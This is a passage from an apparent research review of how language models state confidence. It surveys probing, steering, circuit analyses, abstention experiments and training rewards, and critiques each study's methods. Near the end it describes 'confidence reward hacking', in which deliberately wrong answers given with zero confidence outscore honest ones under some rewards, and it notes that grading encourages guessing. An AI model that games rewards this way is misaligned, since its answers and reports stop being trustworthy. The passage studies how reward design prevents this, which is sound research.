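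They fitted a second probe under a different prompt, which asked the model to rate its chance of solving a problem without solving it. This one predicted the stated confidence with an *R*² of up to 0.85. They then compared the two probes' weights, *u* and *v*, by their cosine:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine between the two sets of weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means that they point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor calibration is a "readout failure", in which the model has a good estimate of its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating a number.

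A near-zero cosine doesn't make the two estimates statistically independent. The correlation between the probes' outputs also depends on how the activations vary together, which their covariance matrix Σ records:

$$r=\frac{u^{T}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^{T}\Sigma u)(v^{T}\Sigma v)}}$$

If one probe uses only the first activation and the other uses only the second, the cosine of their weights is 0. But if the two activations have a correlation of 0.9 across the questions, so do the probes' outputs. When activations are correlated like this, very different weights can also predict the same quantity almost equally well, so the direction a probe finds may not mean much. A low cosine is also the default, because Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 activations per token, and the cosine of two random directions in a space that large is typically about 0.02 from zero.

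The difference between the prompts adds to the problem. One probe read the network just before the model wrote a solution, and the other just before it wrote a number. Even if the model used the same estimate of its accuracy in both cases, it might encode that estimate differently in each.

Miao and Ungar address part of this in an appendix by fitting ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence to the same set of activations. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its *R*². The strongest correlation between a combination of accuracy directions and a combination of confidence directions was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers, and at most 0.40. These checks are better evidence of separation than the cosine, but they show a weak relationship where the cosine suggested none.

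### Directions that oppose each other

Miao and Ungar also computed contrastive directions for confidence and accuracy. For confidence, they subtracted the average activations of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence cases, and they did the same for accuracy. The cosine of the two directions rose to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell to −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same reply. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with assessing it.

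However, the joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had started to reason. The change must therefore come from the wording of the prompt or from preparation for the task.

A cosine of −0.63 also doesn't mean that confidence falls as accuracy rises, because contrastive directions give extra weight to activations that vary a lot. Suppose one activation varies ten times as much as another, and its correlation is 0.1 with accuracy and −0.1 with stated confidence. The other activation's correlation is 0 with accuracy and 0.7 with confidence. The contrastive directions for accuracy and confidence then have a cosine of −0.82, even if the correlation between accuracy and confidence is only −0.01.

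Steering along the confidence direction changes what the model writes. On mathematics problems, it moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. But Miao and Ungar built the steering vector from eleven versions of the confidence prompt, most of which included a note about how confident to be. One told the model to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". They compared high and low ratings of the same question, so the vector must largely capture the effect of those notes. It may represent sounding sure on request, which is closer to the habit reading than to self-assessment.

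They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the model's average rating towards it. On mathematics, calibration error fell from 36.0 to 10.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5 7B and from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral 7B. This shows that a probe trained on the model's past successes and failures can find information about accuracy. The network never had that training, so it may not have had the information in a form it could report.

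### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that make it confident when it is wrong. They had instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they repeated the rating step with the correct answer in its place. They measured the gap between the model's raw scores for high ratings (70 to 99) and low ratings (0 to 30) just before it wrote the number.

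They kept the cases in which inserting the correct answer sharply reduced this gap, and estimated how much each component contributed to the change. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform each token's activations separately. In Qwen, the main contributors were MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama, they were two attention heads in the middle of the network and several MLP blocks, mostly in later layers. Eight of Qwen's top ten components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the other two. Removing 3,000 of Qwen's roughly 528,000 connections reduced its preference for high ratings by at least three quarters on the two sets where the researchers tried it.

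A control experiment tested whether these components respond to the truth. In one case, the question was what Henry Feilden's occupation was, and Qwen had answered "architect". The researchers tried four kinds of replacement and averaged the effects over many questions:

| Replacement | Example | Change in the gap | Top-ten components shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "politician" | −8.50 | 10 |
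| Correct answer, reworded | "political leader" | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | "board game" | −8.68 | 7 |

All four replacements lowered confidence by a similar amount. Confidence depended on whether the model had committed to the answer, and the answer's truth made little difference. Kim and Kang found a much smaller effect of this kind, in which models were slightly more confident in their own wrong answers than in another model's.

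The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because Zhao and colleagues selected cases where a correct answer lowered confidence. They also analysed cases where a correct answer raised confidence, and found a circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. So the network contains parts that raise confidence when the answer is correct, at least on some questions.

Stated confidence should also be indifferent to the truth if it faithfully reports the model's answer distribution. A model usually gives its own answer a higher probability than any replacement, so stated confidence should fall for both "politician" and "priest". It should fall further for "board game", and it did, though only slightly. A more informative test would use a replacement that the model gives in four samples out of ten. Stated confidence would then fall part of the way if it reports the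 distribution, but as far as it did for "priest" if it reflects a bias towards whatever the model had already said.

Zhao and colleagues weakened the ten components by subtracting the average difference between the original and replacement runs. Calibration error on PopQA fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. Much of this gain probably came from lowering ratings overall on questions the models often got wrong. Increasing the steering strength in Llama from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier penalty from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the answers were the same, the ratings probably became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A standard statistical rescaling of the printed numbers, fitted to questions with known answers, produced a lower calibration error than either of their interventions in all four comparisons.

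### Words and numbers can come apart

In most of these experiments, nobody knows how confident the model should be about a particular answer. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, avoided this problem by using brief stories in which logic determines how confident the model should be. In one, a stamp is in a yellow, a white or a black case, and it isn't in the black one. A model asked whether the stamp is in the yellow case should answer that it might be.

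Qwen3-4B wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such stories when it completed a sentence about the stamp. When asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 in 80% of them. The 80% figure may be too high as a measure of the problem, because the prompt asked only for a rating, not for an answer. A 5 could also mean that the model was sure the story left the question open.

Mazzaccara and colleagues broke the activations down into many separate features and picked out 20 that were more active in the uncertain stories and pushed the model towards "might" or "could". Strengthening these features by a factor of 2.5 corrected 32 of the 34 stories in which the model had wrongly written a certain answer. Suppressing them removed all the hedging in stories where the model had correctly hedged, but suppressing the 20 leading features for certainty left its certain answers unchanged. This model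 seems to express certainty by default and to hedge only when a few features trigger it, which fits Liu and Cohan's suggestion that models use confident wording automatically.

The same features had almost no effect on the rating. Tripling their strength corrected 1 of the 241 wrong ratings, even though it made the model say "I don't know" more often. The model already gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 in these cases, so the features had little room to change it. Earlier work such as *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) looked for a single direction that controls hedging in three open models. If hedges and ratings respond this differently to the same features, a direction found for one may not control the other.

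### How far the findings fit together

Differences in timing explain much of the apparent conflict between these findings. Kumaran and colleagues find that a network stores an informative rating after its answer. Miao and Ungar find that stated confidence is largely separate from accuracy, but their probes read the network before any answer exists, so they can't show what it stores afterwards. Zhao and colleagues find components that favour the model's own answer whether or not it is true. These components act at the reporting position, mostly in the later layers. A network could therefore store a useful rating at the line break and then raise it while preparing the number. Its stated confidence would be too high, but would still separate right from wrong answers to some extent.

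The remaining disagreement is about whether confidence tracks correctness. If the stored rating evaluates how well the answer fits the question, it should be lower for a wrong answer than for a right one. Yet in the cases that Zhao and colleagues selected, the model was more confident in its own mistake than in the correct answer. Gemma's verdicts suggest how both could be true, because it could tell right answers from wrong ones but did so least well when the wrong answers were its own. The follow-up measured this with a score called *d*′, where 0 is guessing. The score was 1.67 for Gemma's own wrong answers, 2.57 for plausible substitutes and 5.08 for answers taken from unrelated questions.

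An evaluation that relied on the same faulty knowledge as the answer would produce this pattern. A signal of how strongly the network favours an answer over its alternatives would also produce it, and that signal would be close to a report of the answer distribution. Ghosh and colleagues' results count against the second explanation, at least in small models, because their probe predicted disagreement among samples but its output was almost unrelated to stated confidence. However, they didn't test whether the activations just after the answer affected the stated number, and Kumaran and colleagues didn't sample multiple answers to the same question. An experiment that did both on the same questions could show whether the stored rating follows the answer distribution.

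Size and training could also explain some of the differences. Zhao and colleagues worked mainly with instruction-tuned models of 3 billion parameters and checked one of 7 billion. Miao and Ungar used models of 7 to 8 billion, mostly base versions, and Gemma has 27 billion. All are open models of modest size, and all except Magistral produced their confidence ratings without a reasoning trace first. These methods need access to a network's activations, so only the developers of the largest commercial models could repeat the experiments on them.

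## Whether confidence governs what the model does

If a model's stated confidence reflects an assessment of its answer, the model should be more willing to withhold answers when its stated confidence is low. If the stated confidence is only a tone, it shouldn't help predict what the model does next. Researchers can test this by giving the model the option not to answer.

### An option to decline

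*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 80 billion. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to decline, and the researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option. In a separate run, they showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option for declining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

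The raw token probabilities were much too high, so the researchers flattened them with a temperature fitted on another 1,000 questions. They then modelled the chance of declining as a logistic function of this flattened probability *C* and of how easy the question was:

$$\Pr(\text{decline})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C C+\beta_D D)}}$$

*D* is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. The model is equally likely to answer or decline when the exponent is zero, so its implicit threshold is

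$$C^*=-\frac{\beta_0+\beta_D D}{\beta_C}$$

For Gemma, the fitted values were 2.692 for β₀, −5.575 for β*C* and −0.837 for β*D*. At the average ease of 0.66, the threshold is (2.692 − 0.837 × 0.66) / 5.575 = 0.38, so Gemma tended to answer when its flattened probability was above 38%.

| Model | Questions declined | β*C* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | −4.87 | 77% or 56% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | −5.57 | 38% |
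| DeepSeek | 82% | −5.46 | 74% |
| Qwen3 80B | 44% | −4.51 | 68% |

The paper gives GPT-4o's threshold for declining as 77% confidence, but its coefficients for confidence alone (2.746 and −4.871) give 56%. Whichever is right, a rise of 0.1 in confidence near the threshold made GPT-4o about 12 percentage points less likely to decline. In standardised units, the effect of confidence was roughly ten times that of the question's ease or of any feature of its wording.

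GPT-4o still declined many questions it could have answered correctly. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If it answered the chosen questions the same way in both cases, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right.

The link between token probability and declining is also weaker evidence than it seems. Declining was option 5 in the same list as the answers, so the model was choosing among five tokens instead of four. When the four answers have similar scores, the fifth option can easily score higher than all of them. Token probability would then predict declining well even if the model never assessed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues accept that this part of their evidence fits a first-order account of confidence.

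### Stated confidence predicts declining better than it predicts errors

The ratings are more revealing because the models gave them in words and in a separate run. The table shows how well each measure separated right from wrong answers, and how well a logistic regression predicted when the models declined to answer, with and without the ratings. The measure of fit is a pseudo-*R*², which is 0 with no predictors and usually lower than an ordinary *R*².

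| Model | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence | Fit without ratings | Fit with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

In all four models, stated confidence helped predict whether the model declined to answer, even after accounting for token probability. But it distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. A pure readout of token probability would have added nothing to the prediction, so these results count against that version of the report reading. They also fit poorly with the evaluation reading, under which the extra information in a rating should be about correctness.

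The questions may explain some of this. The same Gemma model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 on ordinary trivia. Here the questions were obscure, and another language model had written the wrong options to look plausible. A sense of familiarity with an answer could predict correctness well on trivia but poorly on questions like these, and still influence whether the model declines to answer.

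### Steering and instructed thresholds

Kumaran and colleagues tested for a causal effect by steering Gemma's activations on 500 further questions. Without steering, the model declined about 28% of questions. Its average rate across layers 30 to 40 was 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

This result is hard to interpret because of how the steering vector was built. It came from comparing cases in which the best answer was far ahead of the option to decline with cases in which it was only slightly ahead. The average probability of declining was 0.12 in the high-confidence cases and 0.27 in the low-confidence ones. The vector therefore partly represents reluctance to decline, so it is to be expected that adding it changed how often the model declined.

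The same problem affects their estimate of how the steering worked. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But their measure of the shift includes the probability the model assigns to the option to decline, which is very close to the outcome they want to explain. The experiment shows that a direction in the network controls whether the model declines, but gives weaker evidence that this direction represents confidence.

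Telling the model where to set its threshold avoids this difficulty. In the last phase, the prompt told each model to answer only if it was more than *T*% confident, with *T* running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. A well-calibrated model that followed the instruction would switch from answering to declining where *T* equals its confidence. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o switched at

$$T^*=-97.6+1.80\,C$$

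with *C* now in percent. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was therefore as likely to decline as to answer when the prompt set the bar at only 46%. The corresponding figures were 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. All four declined too readily at that level of confidence, though DeepSeek was close to the instruction. Adding confidence to a model that already included the instructed threshold raised the fit for GPT-4o from 0.105 to 0.241, so the decisions depended on both.

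It is uncertain how far this generalises, because the behaviour was sometimes hard to produce. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 rewordings of the prompt and used one that made Gemma always decline at a threshold of 100%. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B, which had declined only 4% of questions in the earlier phase. A model can evidently have usable confidence signals and still not use the option to decline, or not follow the instruction to use it.

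### What the gap between two answer scores represents

A confidence signal that predicts choices may still not measure evidence. It could be a crude preference that happens to be stronger on easy questions. Kumaran and colleagues tested for this in a July 2026 study of visual choices, using a theory from neuroscience called statistical decision confidence. The theory defines confidence as the probability that a choice is correct, given the noisy evidence the chooser used.

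Suppose the true evidence in favour of the right answer has strength Δ, and the chooser's internal evidence is *d* = Δ + ε, where ε is noise. The chooser picks the right answer if *d* is positive, and the size of *d* determines its confidence. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average size of *d* is

$$E(|d|\mid\text{correct})=\Delta+\frac{\varphi(\Delta)}{\Phi(\Delta)},\qquad E(|d|\mid\text{error})=\frac{\varphi(\Delta)}{\Phi(-\Delta)}-\Delta$$

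Here φ is the height of the bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it up to that point.

| Strength of evidence (Δ) | Errors | Average size of *d*, correct | Average size of *d*, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

As the evidence gets stronger, the two averages move apart from a common starting point. Neuroscientists call the shape a folded X.

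Kumaran and colleagues used the gap between the model's two answer scores in place of *d*. Qwen 2.5 7B's slopes on the contrast task, +8.08 for correct answers and −1.11 for errors, fit this pattern. Its results also fit when it judged which of two circles was larger (+7.21 and −3.70) and whether a shape was more angular or round.

The score gap also predicted which answers were right among images of similar difficulty. All four models showed the folded X in these simple tasks, except for Gemma 3 12B on the contrast task, where the error line was flat instead of falling.

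The pattern also appeared in factual recall, the kind of task for which users most often want a confidence level. When asked which of two cities has more people, Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, and the true population ratio predicted its choices poorly. But as the ratio grew, the score gap still rose on correct answers (slope +0.30) and fell on errors (−0.15).

The pattern did not fully extend to complex visual reasoning. Qwen and Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning model, answered questions about blurred scenes of coloured objects, such as whether a scene contained equal numbers of two kinds of object. The score gap helped to predict correct answers beyond the amount of blur, but on errors it was flat in three of the four combinations of model and task and rose in the fourth. Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the theory, because blur removes information without favouring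 either answer. Their explanation is reasonable, but the theory still lacks support in the tasks that most resemble ordinary use.

Even a perfect folded X wouldn't show that the network computes a probability, because any quantity that rises steadily with the size of *d* produces the same shape. To tell a probability from raw evidence, the researchers would have to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength. All these results also concern token scores, not the percentages a model prints.

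### When 60% doesn't mean 60%

In the contrast task, Kumaran and colleagues also showed Qwen the image and its answer again, and told it to withdraw the answer if it didn't think the answer had a 60% chance of being right. The score gap predicted whether Qwen withdrew an answer better than the strength of the contrast did (AUROC 0.84 against 0.80), and 99.95% of the answers Qwen kept were right.

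This policy is near-optimal, as the paper calls it, only in the order in which Qwen withdrew answers. Qwen withdrew 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of those were right. Someone who followed the instruction with calibrated confidence would have kept far more. The researchers chose the 60% figure because, in preliminary tests, Qwen kept nearly every answer under more permissive prompts and withdrew nearly every answer under stricter ones.

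The paper also reports that Qwen's decisions matched those of a simple threshold on the score gap in 91.6% of trials. Two unrelated policies that each withdrew 87.7% of answers would match in about 78% of trials, so the agreement exceeds chance, but by less than the 91.6% figure suggests. Qwen's decisions depended on a graded internal signal, but the percentage in the prompt had little to do with the threshold at which it withdrew an answer.

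### Confidence as commitment

Stated confidence could predict whether a model declines to answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, because it measures how ready the model is to stand by the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this with a different sequence. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing that a decision would follow. Later it saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". The main tests used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B without reasoning, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, for eight combinations of model and question set.

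For each confidence measure, Kumaran took the AUROC for predicting the later decision and subtracted the AUROC for predicting correctness. A positive gap means the measure predicts the decision better than it predicts correctness.

| Confidence measure | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Stated, as a label | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
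| Stated, as a number | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.25 |

The median for numbers excludes one combination in which Gemma 4 gave 100 as its answer in over 98% of cases. In another analysis, the later decision explained 11% to 48% of the variance in the labels after Kumaran controlled for correctness, while correctness explained at most 5% after he controlled for the decision. Kumaran also reports the same difference between decision and correctness in four reasoning models, on questions that included very hard ones from Humanity's Last Exam.

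A gap like this can arise even if the model is honestly trying to estimate correctness when it states its confidence. Suppose a model poorly estimates its chance of being right and answers the user whenever the estimate is above 70%. The estimate then predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If it separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.6, the gap is +0.4. To address this problem, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything it shared with token probability. What remained still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness.

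This rules out the idea that stated confidence predicts commitment only through evidence already in token probability. What remains may be a consistent mistake rather than a readiness to commit. If a model mistakes familiarity with a name for knowledge, it will state high confidence and stand by its answer, and subtracting token probability won't remove that error. People who overestimate their knowledge of a subject do the same, and we would still say their confidence is about whether they are right.

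The way the questions were asked may also favour stated confidence. Rating an answer and deciding whether to release it both require the model to review a finished answer, whereas the token probability is taken as the model chooses its answer. In the earlier abstention experiment, where declining was one of the listed options, token probability predicted declining better than stated confidence for DeepSeek, slightly better for GPT-4o, slightly worse for Qwen and worse for Gemma. The advantage of stated confidence may therefore depend partly on how closely the decision resembles a request for a rating.

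### Could caution explain both?

A cautious style might explain why low stated confidence goes with declining to answer, but only if the caution varies between questions, because the analyses compare questions within the same model. For example, the model might respond more cautiously to questions about dates or obscure prizes, giving low ratings and declining more often on those subjects without assessing any particular answer.

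To control for this, the abstention experiment's fits in the table above account for how easy each question was, how closely articles retrieved from Wikipedia matched it, and ten numerical features that summarise its meaning. Stated confidence still improved the prediction in every model. But the controls are incomplete. The ease scores came from GPT-4o even for the other models, and the ten features captured only 23% of the variation in the questions' numerical representations, so a model could be cautious about subjects that these features don't distinguish.

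Gemma's activations provide a better control. Before the model saw any option to decline, its activations at the end of the four-option prompt predicted whether it would later decline, even after the researchers controlled for stated confidence and token probability (AUROC 0.77). Activations at the end of the question, before the four answers appeared, were less predictive (0.62). Most of the information therefore seems to depend on how the model processed the candidate answers, since caution about the subject should already have been detectable at the end of the question. Kumaran and colleagues don't know what information the activations contain beyond the two confidence measures.

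Steering holds the question fixed, so differences in subject matter can't explain its effect, but a steering vector could itself represent caution. Kumaran's later study improves on the first by taking a direction specific to stated confidence from Gemma 4's activations before any mention of abstaining. Steering along this direction changed the model's later decisions. Kumaran attributes both the stated rating and the decision to a shared internal state, rather than concluding that the rating causes the decision. It remains unclear whether that state represents a judgment about the answer or something closer to caution.

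In both studies, the models gave their ratings separately from their decisions, so the printed rating could not have affected the decision in the way that a person's public statement might. An experimenter could test for this effect by writing "95%" or "40%" into the conversation before the model decides. To separate caution from judgment, they could raise the penalty for a wrong answer and ask for a confidence rating each time. A higher penalty is a reason to decline more often, but it doesn't make the answer less likely to be right. If the rating fell as the penalty rose, it would at least partly measure caution.

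### What a user's reply changes

A user's reply may change a model's confidence without changing its answer, so conversations can also test whether confidence governs what the model does. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) had models answer short factual questions and then varied the user's reply: the user asked again, agreed, suggested a plausible wrong answer, or gave the right one. Tran tracked the model's stated confidence and the likelihood of its answer, averaged over the answer's tokens to adjust for length.

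In Qwen2.5 7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed the same or rose. The likelihood of the answer often rose on the same turns. Tran also asked the model whether its answer was true and measured the probability of "true". That probability barely changed when the user asked again or agreed, but it fell by an average of 0.85 when the user's wrong suggestion made the model abandon a right answer.

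An answer that is already in the conversation is easy to repeat, so the rising likelihood doesn't mean that the model became surer of the fact. The fall in stated confidence is harder to defend, because it happened even when the user simply asked again, without an objection that would justify doubt. Tran links the fall to the number of turns, not to evidence. After one reply, the calibration error of stated confidence went down, as it usually does when an overconfident model lowers its numbers for any reason, while the calibration error of the likelihood went up.

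Tran found the fall in stated confidence mainly in Qwen2.5 7B, so it isn't a general effect of conversation. Results also varied between models for a probe trained on first answers and then left unchanged. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, which suggests that the probe followed whichever answer the model settled on. This pattern had some support in Llama 3 8B but didn't hold up on new questions in four other models. The study observed these signals without changing the activations, so it can't show which of them affects the model's behaviour.

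Qwen2.5 7B often withdrew flat answers it had repeated under questioning once it was allowed to abstain, so repetition was not a reliable sign of commitment either. Tran collected 81 questions on which the model repeated a wrong answer when asked again. Asking further times corrected two of them, asking in a fresh chat corrected none, and telling the model the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%. When Tran offered it the option to abstain, the model did so on 94% of the questions where it had kept a wrong answer and on 62% of those where it had kept a right one.

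## How training shapes stated confidence

Two stages of training can affect how sure a model sounds. A base model learns from its training text how people write when they are sure. Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, then rewards some answers more than others. Developers can also use this stage to make stated confidence match how often the model is right, or how often it would repeat its answer.

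### Tracing a number back to training texts

If a model states its confidence out of habit, texts about confidence should affect the number more than texts about the subject of the question. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, built a method called TracVC to compare the two influences. They asked models a question, then asked for the probability that the answer was correct. They searched the training data for the ten texts that shared the most words with the question and answer, and for the ten that shared the most with the request for a probability and the model's reply. For the Olympics question, the first search might find texts about St. Louis, and the second might find a survey about how sure people feel.

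They estimated each text's influence from gradients. A gradient shows how the model's internal numbers should change to make a text more likely. Xia and colleagues took the cosine between the gradient for the training text and the gradient for the whole exchange, so a high value means that learning the text would also make the exchange more likely. They then compared every content text with every confidence text for the same question:

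$$ccr=\frac{\text{pairs in which the content text has more influence}}{\text{pairs in which the confidence text has more influence}}$$

A score above 1 means that content texts usually have more influence. The study covered 11 open OLMo and Llama models, including checkpoints from different stages of post-training, and 4,817 questions. These are the scores for the three finished OLMo models:

| Model | Score | Pairs won by content texts | Score without the stated number |
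|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better grounded in content and may imitate expressions of certainty, but their evidence about size comes from a single 13-billion-parameter model. Some stages of post-training raised the score in OLMo 7B and Llama but not in the two OLMo 2 models. Post-training generally didn't move a model's score across 1, so the researchers suspect that pre-training matters more.

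A bigger problem is that the scores in the last column of the table are similar, which means that the result hardly depends on the number the model stated. Xia and colleagues also take this similarity as a sign that the method is robust. The gradient covers the question, the answer and the request, and the stated number is only a few tokens at the end. The score may therefore show which texts resemble the exchange as a whole, without explaining why the model wrote 0.95 instead of 0.60.

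The search also misses relevant texts that use different words, and estimates for individual texts can poorly predict what would happen if developers retrained the model without them. Even perfect estimates wouldn't show whether stated confidence is a habit, because a model that carefully evaluated its answers would still need texts about confidence to learn how people write probabilities.

### Why post-training might favour certainty

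Developers often ask raters to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict the raters' preferences, and then train the language model to get a high reward. Raters who can't check the facts may prefer the more assertive answer. If, for example, the reward model has learned to add 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for leaving out a hedge, the language model can gain 0.1 on every question by dropping its hedges, even when its answer is probably wrong.

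How much this contributes depends on what raters prefer. The *MetaFaith* preference study can't show what they prefer, because all its answers came from models that had been asked to hedge. Reinforcement learning doesn't always make models more overconfident. In experiments in *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a standard version of it raised Llama 3 8B's calibration error from 0.265 to 0.309 but lowered Mistral 7B's from 0.273 to 0.182.

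A second possible cause is grading that gives nothing for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most evaluations reward guessing, as many school exams do. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it can expect eight more right answers and 32 wrong ones.

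| Grading | Guesses when unsure | Says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Right 1, wrong 0, "I don't know" 0 | 68 | 60 |
| Right 1, wrong −3, "I don't know" 0 | −28 | 60 |

The penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. In general, setting the threshold at *t* requires a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of widely used benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would leave the incentive to guess in place in the other benchmarks. The change would help only if the model could tell the 40 doubtful questions from the other 60.

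All-or-nothing grading explains why a model would guess, but not why it would claim to be sure. "Chicago, but I'm only 20% sure" gets the same score as "Chicago, and I'm certain". Because the stated confidence doesn't affect the score, it can drift up or down.

Training on correctness favours giving the same answer every time, even when the evidence is divided. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a small decision model, points out that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is largest on average when all the probability goes on one option. Suppose the evidence gives St. Louis a 60% chance of being right and Chicago 40%. A model that samples its answers in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one that always answers "St. Louis" is right 60% of the time. For the second model, "100% sure" would accurately describe its samples, although two in five of its answers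 would be wrong.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives an early and much-cited example of calibration getting worse in post-training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, cite it for the claim that standard reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. In their own experiments on stated numerical confidence, they trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They rewarded only right answers and asked for confidence only after training.

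On new HotpotQA questions, the trained model was right 63.0% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. On six other datasets, it was right 53.9% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.46. A model with the same accuracy that wrote "100%" after every answer would have the same calibration errors and the same AUROC, 0.50. But the base model was already very overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.53 on HotpotQA. That error fell after training because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

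### Rewards for calibrated numbers

Developers can remove the incentive to guess by rewarding the stated number as well as the answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives such a reward from threshold grading. A threshold of 75% would suit only some users, so the method averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence *c* is above the threshold.

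The calculation is simplest if a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, which leaves the break-even point at *t*. Averaging then gives *c* − *c*²/2 for a right answer and −*c*²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling both gives

$$R_{\text{right}}=1-(1-c)^2,\qquad R_{\text{wrong}}=-c^2$$

Damani and colleagues proposed a training reward, called RLCR, that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right.

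The point for correctness is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, an answer given with an honest 70% confidence has an expected reward of −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0. Adding the point doesn't always solve the problem. With the logarithmic penalty, an honest 50% has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the deliberate error still scores higher. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking". They prove which rewards prevent it and report that it can occur on practical datasets under other rewards.

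The Brier reward worked well for Damani and colleagues:

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

AUROC also rose, so the model did more than lower all its confidence scores. Confidence was still off by an average of 0.21 on the other datasets, so calibration transferred only partly.

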